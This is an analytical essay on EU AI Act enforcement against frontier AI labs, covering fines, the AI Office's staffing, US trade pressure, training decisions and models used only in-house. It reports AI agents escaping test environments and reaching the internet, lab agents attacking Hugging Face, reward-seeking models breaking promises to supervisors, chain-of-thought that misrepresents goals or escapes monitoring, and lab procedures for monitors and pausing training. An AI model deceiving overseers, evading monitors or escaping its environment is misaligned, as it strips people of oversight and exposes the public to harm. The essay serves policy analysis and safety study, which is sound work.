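The European Commission can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a lab that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, mishandles a request for information, disobeys a measure under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. It must consider any commitments the lab made in a code of practice.

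Before fining a lab, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The lab can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. Several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time.

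### The first four months

Nearly all of these powers are still unused, as far as anyone outside the Commission knows.

| Step | Legal basis | Can refusal lead to a fine? | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Informal, or "structured dialogue" under Articles 91 to 93 | No | Since August 2025 |
| Request for information | Article 91 | Yes, at least after a binding request | More than 30 companies |
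| Evaluation with compelled access | Article 92 | Yes | None |
| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | Yes | None |
| Fine | Article 101 | Not applicable | None |

News reports give different dates for the first requests. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and is a good source because Mätzler's law firm represents model providers. Henning, writing on 26 August, also places the first use of the powers in that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, which is when the Commission publicly confirmed the letters.

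The accounts also differ on who received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henning, however, reports that the letters to more than 30 companies were about copyright and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Henning adds that some makers of the most advanced models received a separate set of safety questions. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Most likely, then, dozens of companies heard from the Commission, but only a few had to explain how they manage dangerous capabilities.

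Those few providers had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Henning that some providers didn't get these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal cooperation can apparently spare a lab a formal request, which gives labs a decent incentive to cooperate. It also means the public can't tell from the requests which labs worry the Commission.

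In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said on 6 December that it was still assessing the replies.

### Is the AI Office big enough?

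In mid-2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Office had grown since December 2024, when *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put the total at around 85, with only about 30 working on the Act. Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, called the Office "massively understaffed".

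The Office may still be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The safety unit's 40 people aren't directly comparable, since other parts of the Office also supervise these models. But those 40 have to read the Model Reports of every signatory, follow up incidents, and be ready to evaluate a frontier model at short notice.

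The EU AI Office struggles to hire, and money is only part of the reason. In Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the policy researcher Siddhi Pal explains that few Europeans have the right expertise, and that many who do move to the United States for higher pay or prefer other European cities to Brussels. The implementing regulation partly gets around this by letting the Commission hire outside experts for a particular evaluation.

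Others think the Office is too timid. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

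It is a bit early to call four months of letter-writing a failure, because EU enforcement is slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and took two years to impose its first fine. The signatories' second request is harder to answer. If the Office can't check a lab's test results, it could enforce every deadline in the Code and still miss a false reassurance about pathogens.

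### What 3% comes to

Anthropic is a useful example because its finances recently became public. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports, from a securities filing, that the company had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, so a 3% fine would be just over $2 billion. This would equal about 0.2% of the roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments listed in the same filing, which are mostly for computing and infrastructure.

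This comparison makes the fine look a bit too small, because the commitments are spread over future years while the fine is a single payment, and money that a company has promised to spend on data centres isn't money it has in the bank. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and a $2 billion fine would be more than three times as large. Still, the comparison shows that Anthropic is planning on a scale where a fine of this size wouldn't determine whether it builds the next model.

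The law also bases the maximum fine on revenue in the preceding financial year, not on the annualised figure, so the cap lags behind the current size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Multiplying that by four gives $5.6 billion for 2025, and a maximum fine of about $170 million if the Commission takes its decision in 2026. A decision in 2027 would use revenue for 2026. The growth rates in the filing imply roughly $33 billion in the first three quarters of that year. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year comes to $50 billion and the maximum fine to $1.5 billion.

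A lab owned by a larger company could face a far larger fine. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, as it does in competition cases, the cap for the same offence would be over $12 billion.

Whether a fine deters a lab depends on what the lab would gain by breaking the rules. If a lab sees a one-in-five chance of having to pay the $2 billion fine, its expected cost is about $400 million. If skipping a safety test brings a launch forward by a week, the breach is profitable only if the new model raises revenue by about 30% during that week. If it brings the launch forward by three months, an increase of 2.4% is enough. The one-in-five odds are invented, but at any odds a fixed cap deters small shortcuts much better than large ones.

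Losing the European market would cost Anthropic far more than the fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, which is an assumption and not a disclosed figure, a ban would cost it over $13 billion a year at the current rate, more than six times the fine. The Commission might also have trouble collecting a fine from a company with few assets in Europe, since American courts don't generally enforce foreign governments' penalties, but it can block sales in Europe without an American court's help.

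### Comply everywhere, or leave Europe out

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how European rules spread when companies find it easier to follow one standard worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They distinguished this spread through companies from a second route, in which other governments copy the EU's laws.

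There is a good case for a single testing process. When a lab measures how well its model helps with pathogens, the results apply in every country because the model is the same everywhere. The lab would have no good reason to hire a second team to run a worse test for Americans. So the European duties could plausibly shape how a lab tests all its models, even if the reports go only to the AI Office.

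Release decisions are different. Companies have repeatedly held products back from the EU:

- Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. It arrived there in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had raised concerns.
- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from EU iPhones in 2024, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. It released them there in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch.
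- Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models (ones that handle images as well as text) in the EU, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 duly denied those models to people and companies based in the EU.

These cases were mostly about privacy and competition law, so they are only indirect evidence of how a lab would respond to safety duties. But they suggest that withholding a product is attractive when the company doesn't know what the regulator will accept, expects a delay of only a few months, and can earn well from the product elsewhere in the meantime. A frontier lab with a borderline model could be in this position.

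Losing a market has also made a lab comply. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored it within a month, with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. But OpenAI only had to change some web pages and procedures. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability would cost far more, and a lab might prefer to wait.

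For catastrophic risk, the bigger problem is that a recall applies only in the EU, because the definitions in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* tie these powers to the Union market. If the Commission recalled the Californian lab's model, Europeans would lose access, but the lab would keep the weights and could go on selling the model to Americans and using it for its own research. A terrorist outside the EU could still ask it about pathogens, and a resulting outbreak could spread to Europe. If the lab had released the weights for download, copies would remain on computers inside Europe too.

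A recall therefore reduces the danger mainly by costing the lab money, which gives it a reason to fix the model for everyone. A recall is least useful against a lab that cares more about reaching the next generation of AI than about this year's European sales.

### Pressure from Washington

The EU also has to consider how the American government will react. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and digital taxes on American companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In November, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, after the Commission fined X €120 million, the United States barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online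 hate and disinformation from entering the country.

This sort of pressure can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The EU's response has been mixed. In July 2025 the Commission ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but that November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, and the delay is now law. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) found that trade negotiations and demands for deregulation from industry and member states were reshaping the EU's enforcement priorities that autumn. Large European companies had also asked for a delay, so it is hard to know how much Trump contributed to it. The duties on general-purpose models remain in place, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule.

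The EU could find it harder to actually use those powers against an American lab. Fortune (2026) noted in July that the EU's recent antitrust fines on American technology companies had irked Trump. If he responded with tariffs, each extra percentage point would come to about €5 billion a year, since the EU exported over €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. That is more than twice the largest fine in the Anthropic example. A commissioner who wanted to recall an American model would have to persuade colleagues that the safety benefit was worth the risk to European carmakers and drug companies.

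According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. An agreement that included the United States could restrict a model in the country where it runs, which a European recall can't do.

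## Whether the rules reach training decisions

Fines and recalls come after training, when a lab has already made four choices that bear directly on catastrophe:

- how much computing power to spend on training, which largely determines how capable the model becomes;
- what to reward during *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a *grader*, usually an automated one, scores the model's attempts at tasks;
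- whether to keep the model's reasoning in a form that people can read;
- whether to stop when something looks wrong.

The law already measures compute, but not rewards or readable reasoning. The evidence on those two is much newer, mostly from the second half of 2026.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

A model that has learned to pursue high scores is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers want, because a decent grader rewards the same behaviour in both cases.

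*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second version on documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave both versions a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

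The copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For a copy from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points because more reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend more on which grader its documents described.

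These copies lacked the safety training that a lab gives a model before release, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that customers used. The trend was stronger on some tests than others. But labs are adding more reinforcement learning with each generation, and Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as they do.

This makes safety tests even less reliable. A model that pursues high scores will also do well on a safety test if it can infer what the testers want, so a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is scoring it.

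### Reasoning that people can read

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Labs use this text, the *chain of thought*, to catch models planning something they shouldn't. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere have found cases where the chain of thought misrepresents a model's goals. Reading it is still one of the better ways to catch such planning, but the method is becoming less reliable.

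The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The previous best among models the institute had tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much work silently can leave a lot of its reasoning out of the text. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

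OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the loss of monitorability results partly from labs' decisions and partly from models improving. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, so part of the loss comes with capability. But labs choose a model's architecture (the design of its network), and some changes to it have the same effect. Labs also choose whether to use reinforcement learning and text from other models in training, both of which can give a model more control over what appears in its chain of thought.

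A lab can also train a model to make its reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it. This helped in all three tested research models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It is unclear how much monitorability a frontier lab could recover this way, or how much doing so would reduce performance.

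*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) anticipated the problem, warning that readable reasoning might depend on how labs happened to be training models at the time. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the paper's authors.

### When the duties begin

The European Commission holds that some AI Act duties apply while a lab is developing a model it intends to sell, even though the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission's set of questions and answers from early 2025, lists notification, documentation of training and testing, and the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

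Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which the model picks up its general abilities from an enormous quantity of data. It also covers everything the provider does to develop the model after that. The lifecycle therefore includes reinforcement learning but not the small experiments before the large run. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission will read the law.

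That starting point is fairly early, but the duty to assess would begin just after a lab has settled on an architecture for the main training run. OpenAI found that architecture is one of the things that can make reasoning harder to monitor. The lab would still have to consider the resulting risk later, when changing course would mean starting again.

Once the run is under way, the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess risk "along the entire model lifecycle". In practice this mostly means lighter tests at points the lab picks in advance, for instance after a certain amount of time or compute. The lab can leave the full assessment until shortly before launch.

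| Training decision | What the EU rules require | What the lab still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute to use | Notify the Commission if the total will pass 10^25 operations | Any amount |
| What to reward | Document the training methods and what the lab built the model to optimise; assess and mitigate the risks | The tasks, the graders and the scores |
| Whether reasoning stays readable | Under the Code, tell the AI Office if reasoning becomes harder to read | The architecture and training methods |
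| Whether to stop after a warning sign | Under the Code, continue only if the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

No EU rule caps the size of a training run or prohibits any particular reward. The Code lists transparency into chains of thought among its examples of emerging safety measures, so a lab can choose that safeguard or a different one.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closest in European law to a duty to stop training. As quoted by Pistillo, it commits signatories to "only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its sale or use, if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the lab has to make them acceptable before continuing. The steps the measure lists are keeping the model off the market, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. It doesn't list halting a training run,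 though its general wording covers that.

Signatories judge this by criteria they write themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, sets three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second if it performs complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. It is good that OpenAI made this part of its official definition of danger. But apart from the parts about AI improving itself, OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment". An outsider would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken such a rule.

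The summary also sets a firmer rule for release than for training. If the remaining risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" until OpenAI adds enough safeguards. For development, OpenAI writes only that a model within acceptable limits "may be approved" to continue, without stating what happens to the training of a model that exceeds them.

The first check comes from other people at the same company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the voluntary safety policy it keeps alongside the European one, assigns a group of the company's leaders to make recommendations. Top management can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Outside the company, the AI Office can read the criteria and object to them, but training can continue without its agreement. Because the Code is voluntary, the Office would ultimately have to show that the lab had breached Article 55 itself.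 Independent evaluators test the model but aren't asked to approve the standard it has to meet.

### Three days to the threshold

Even a well-staffed regulator would have trouble keeping up with a training run. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a training run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under three days and reaches South Korea's threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days.

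Suppose that a lab commits to such a run a month ahead, stops pre-training at 10^26 operations, and spends the next 90 days on reinforcement learning and testing before it launches in Europe. The dates come out like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −30 | The lab decides on the run and knows it will pass 10^25 |
| −16 | Notification due, if the two weeks run from that decision |
| 0 | Pre-training starts, and with it the model's lifecycle |
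| 3 | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| 17 | Notification due, if the two weeks run from the crossing |
| 29 | Pre-training ends |
| 119 | Launch; Model Report due |
| About 140 | Full Model Report due, if the lab qualifies for the extra 15 business days |

The law is better read as setting the earlier notification date, and the European Commission expects talks with labs to begin early in development. By the later date, the training run would already have used nearly six times the compute threshold and be more than half finished.

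However, the notification only announces a large model. The AI Office doesn't learn how the lab trained it until day 119, weeks or months after the lab made most of its decisions about rewards. The office could ask questions sooner, and a cooperative lab would probably answer, but an unwilling lab could argue that it has not yet placed anything on the market.

### Constraint or paperwork?

The best argument that these duties constrain training is that a lab has to plan training around the assessment. If a model fails its assessment on day 119, the lab has wasted months of work and a great deal of money. A lab that will have to argue in the Model Report that the risk of losing control is acceptable therefore spends least by dealing with that risk before reinforcement learning begins.

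Written criteria are also harder to abandon than unwritten ones. OpenAI can rewrite its voluntary framework at any time, and was doing so in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It can also rewrite its European framework, but it must send the new version to the AI Office.

Davies and Bearman (2026) make a related argument about readable reasoning in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Having to report a decline in readability hurts a lab's reputation, and each lab may be more willing to accept the drawbacks of keeping reasoning readable if it can see that its rivals are doing the same. They propose five indicators for labs to report. At least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has already reported each indicator, so the information can be produced, though no lab reports all five.

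GPT-6 Astra has been the best test so far of whether the rules reach training decisions, and the result wasn't encouraging. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier ones. Under the Code, as Constantin notes, companies file this kind of disclosure with the AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier. OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman, who favour disclosure, concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

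The public facts fit a rule that records a training decision without changing it, though the Commission may have objected in private and OpenAI may have added safeguards that satisfied the Commission. OpenAI could release Astra without breaking the Code as long as it judged the risk acceptable by criteria it had written itself.

Another weakness of the planning argument is that a lab can only plan around problems its tests will find. The argument holds reasonably well for knowledge of pathogens, because a lab can measure what a model knows and remove dangerous material from the training data. It holds much less well for a model that has learned to please graders, because training the model to pass the safety test might just teach it what the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment training in general. So the duties probably put some real pressure on training decisions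 where the concern is misuse, but rather little where it is loss of control.

### What did stop training in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its frontier training twice in 2026. The first interruption followed an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

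Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company looked for more evidence that the model would behave well.

The second pause began on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be working offline reached the public internet during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the affected run and later suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It abandoned the affected run and, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), planned to start a new one with more work on alignment, even though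 the old run had already penalised escapes of this kind. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

Foreign rules don't seem to have played a part in OpenAI's pauses. In its August statement, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and its own framework as its reasons for pausing, and didn't mention European law. The timing also suggests this. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, after OpenAI had announced the first pause, and asked about escaped agents in October, when the second was over. The American government wasn't demanding a halt either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) describes pressure from lawmakers and technical experts to slow down, but also quotes President Trump insisting that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

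The top cyber tier in OpenAI's European framework is worded almost identically to part of the Critical threshold in its voluntary one. Both describe a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. If OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model met the voluntary threshold, it couldn't rule out the European tier either, and continuing without stronger safeguards might have broken its commitment under the Code as well. But most of the voluntary framework dates from 2023, according to Axios, two years before the Code. The European rule most likely duplicated a promise that OpenAI had already made and was going to keep.

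That could still be useful at a lab with weaker promises, or at OpenAI if keeping its promises becomes less convenient. The other labs' reactions show how much depends on each company's own standards. Anthropic, which has also signed the Code, told Axios in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. 北京商报 reported that by late September Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

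The pauses also show how quickly a lab may have to decide to stop. Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. The AI Office could never make that decision from Brussels, but it could check that a lab has such a procedure and hasn't quietly switched it off. A lab would be tempted to do so because the monitoring adds, by OpenAI's estimate, roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The Code doesn't currently set a time limit for stopping a training run after an alert.

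## Whether the rules reach models used only inside a lab

If a lab never releases a model, it may never have to submit the Model Report, which is due at launch and would give the AI Office its best view of the model. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model at all, and no court has ruled on the question.

### What labs do with the models they keep

Lab staff often work with versions of models that refuse nothing and have permission to change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper describe less obvious differences between internal models and the products customers use. An employee can rewrite the instructions that govern an internal model and turn it towards something harmful, either on purpose or through a badly written prompt. Internal models can also call on each other, and a group of them may behave in ways that none did when the lab tested them separately. A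 lab can also keep training an internal model on the company's own code, which makes the model better at navigating the company's computers.

Building the next model is the internal use that matters most for catastrophic risk. If an internal model with a hidden flaw designs experiments or writes training code, the flaw could carry over into its successors, including ones the lab later sells.

AI already does some of this work. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but Amodei has also said that Claude, the company's AI model, plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Pistillo quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the company called it "plausible" that models with good supporting software might not be far from fully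 automating an entry-level researcher's job, though Opus 4.5 couldn't do that.

Labs also have reasons to keep their best models for themselves. Kwon and Casper argue that where a lead in capability is decisive, companies will want to use their strongest systems for work that is too strategically important or too risky to expose to outsiders. If they did, a law that applied only to models on sale would not cover the most dangerous ones.

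### How using a model can count as selling it

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and much of the legal argument depends on the difference. A *model* is the trained network, and a *system* is a model plus whatever lets it do things, such as a chat window, a code editor or permission to start jobs on a server. The duties on general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the market. The rules for systems can also be triggered by *putting into service*, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".

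So if the Californian lab gives an internal coding agent to engineers in a Dublin office, it has arguably put a system into service, even though no customer has ever seen it. This has little effect on its own, because the Act's heavy duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control, and writing AI software isn't on the list. The duties relevant to catastrophic risk apply to models.

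Recital 97 may connect the two. A *recital* is an introductory paragraph in an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which isn't a rule itself. This one changes direction several times:

1. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
2. But the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as nobody's rights are affected.
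3. Systemic-risk models, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
4. The definition of a general-purpose model should leave out models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market.

The third step is the strongest textual basis for covering a dangerous internal model. It comes straight after the exception for internal processes, so the natural reading is that systemic-risk models don't get that exception. A lab's lawyers would reply that no obligation is "relevant" to a model that has never been on the market, and they would also cite the fourth step.

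Another route is Article 2(1)(c), which covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a lab that runs a research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them. Treating a model sold in Europe as an output of the system that helped to build it seems a stretch, because Recital 22 explains the clause as a guard against evasion, with the example of a European company that hands work to a contractor abroad. The clause also covers only AI systems, so it applies to the lab's research system but not to the model underneath.

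The rules apply most clearly to a model that a lab has released and also uses in-house. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after launch. A version with the refusals removed, which only staff can use, would therefore fall under the same duty to assess and mitigate risks as the version on sale, even if the lab gave it a different name. But a new pre-training run starts a new model, and it is again unclear whether the rules apply if the lab uses that model only in-house.

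### The clauses that keep models out

Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a lab never places a model on the market, this exclusion could apply indefinitely. Because the exclusion is in an article, it carries more weight than Recital 97.

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if science is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" it and brought it into use. Labs do use their internal models for research, but the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exemption too narrow to cover a general-purpose model that is also used for, say, legal work. Recital 25 adds that any other system that may be used for research and development stays under the Act.

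Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) instead concerns work done by a model. The scope of Article 2(8) is still unclear. Pistillo notes that it could cover everything from early planning to reinforcement learning, or only some of those stages.

The last obstacle is that "own use" has to be "in the Union". The location of the servers doesn't matter much, because a European who uses a chatbot running in Texas is still using it on the EU market. But if a model runs on American servers and all its users are in San Francisco, the Act may not apply at all, in which case no exemption is needed.

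### Two arguments for coverage

Pistillo argues that these clauses are more consistent than they seem. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts a lab's research on a model until the lab puts the model to use, whether for customers or for its own staff. After that, the Act applies unless the lab built the model purely for science. Models come under the Act once the lab has built them into a system, and since an internal model can't do much without tools and permissions, nearly every useful one would count.

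Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law to separate science from product development. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it counts scaling up production in a pilot plant as product development. By analogy, training a small, deliberately flawed model to study its flaws would be science, and so would examining a model's internals to see how it works. Improving the reinforcement learning that goes into the next commercial model would be product development. An AI that automates a lab's research would mostly be doing product development, so Article 2(6) would not exempt it.

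The analogy is useful but imperfect, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is large but clearly scientific, and a new learning method might begin as a scientific curiosity and become the basis of the lab's next product.

A strong point in favor of Pistillo's reading is that it avoids a gap legislators are unlikely to have wanted. If the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a lab's weaker AI and exempt its strongest.

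The weakest part of Pistillo's argument is its reliance on Recital 97. Pistillo sets aside Recital 109, which seems to widen the research exemption, because a recital can't override an article. A lab could make the same objection to using Recital 97 to treat internal use as placing a model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote, is also a problem unless the sentence on systemic-risk models cancels it. Pistillo also leaves open what "in the Union" means, though whether the rules apply to an American lab's internal models depends almost entirely on it.

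Andrš wrote *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) after OpenAI disclosed that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in July's break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš concludes that the Act may cover models a lab never releases, and that companies can't assume otherwise. This is sensible advice for a company, since a lab that wrongly assumes its model is exempt risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. It is less useful to a regulator, who would have to show that the Act does cover the model. The conclusion is weakest for research models with no European users, the kind that prompted the paper.

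In September, two months after the EU amended the Act, Andrš still had to ask whether it applies to models used only inside a lab. Legislators could have settled this in the amendment but evidently didn't.

### Four models

**A model awaiting release.** Suppose the Californian lab has finished a model, plans to launch it in Europe in four months, and lets its engineers use it in the meantime. This is the easiest of the four cases, because the Commission holds that the duties on a model intended for the market begin with pre-training. Under the Code, the lab should also do a new assessment if it gives the model new tools.

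A lab that cancels a launch could argue that the model was only ever a research model, so the duties never applied. Labs are most likely to cancel when safety tests go badly, so the law might not cover a model that a lab found too dangerous to sell but still uses in-house.

A small model that a lab trains to study deception and never means to release is exempt under Article 2(6), which is little cause for concern. If an unreleased research model comes from the same pre-training run as a product on sale in Europe, the Commission's guidelines treat it as part of that product, and the lab has to assess its risks. A powerful research model with its own pre-training run is covered only if Pistillo's reading holds and somebody uses the model in the EU. A lab could easily avoid that by blocking its European offices from using it.

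In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, only to selected organisations. Under the law, this is closer to a sale than to internal use, because the definition of placing on the market includes free supply and sets no minimum number of customers. If even one partner used Mythos in Frankfurt, Anthropic would have to submit a Model Report.

The answer would change if every partner used the model only in America. A partner might still build the model into a product and sell that product in Europe, but under the guidelines Anthropic could avoid responsibility if it had excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The partner would then become the provider.

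*New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), by GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms, presents the restricted release as an example of labs adapting to the European rules. The release matches the staged access and vetted users that EU guidance suggests. But Anthropic had other obvious reasons not to release a hacking tool to the public, so this is poor evidence that the rules changed anything. Limiting a release to a few partners also makes it easier to leave Europeans out, and if a lab does so, the AI Office has no right to a report on a model that could be used to attack European companies.

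A model that automates research inside a California lab is the case that matters most for loss of control, and the one where the Act is weakest. Neither research exemption clearly protects the lab, because the model wasn't built only for science and the lab is already using it. But the model has no European users, so it doesn't meet the "own use in the Union" condition.

The Commission's guidelines offer one argument that the EU's rules cover models used only inside a lab. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in-house for work that is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". If an AI does most of the work of developing a chatbot that Europeans pay for, the lab would struggle to provide the chatbot without it. On this view, the EU's claim gets stronger as labs automate more of their research. The counterargument is that "providing" a service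 means running it, as when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, not developing it. Since the guidelines don't bind the courts, a lab that sued would have a decent chance of winning.

If the EU established that its rules cover a model used only inside a lab, it would get a risk assessment and could fine the lab for breaking the rules. The AI Office still couldn't shut the model down, because its powers to restrict or recall a model apply to the EU market, where this model has never been released.

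### What the Commission has said
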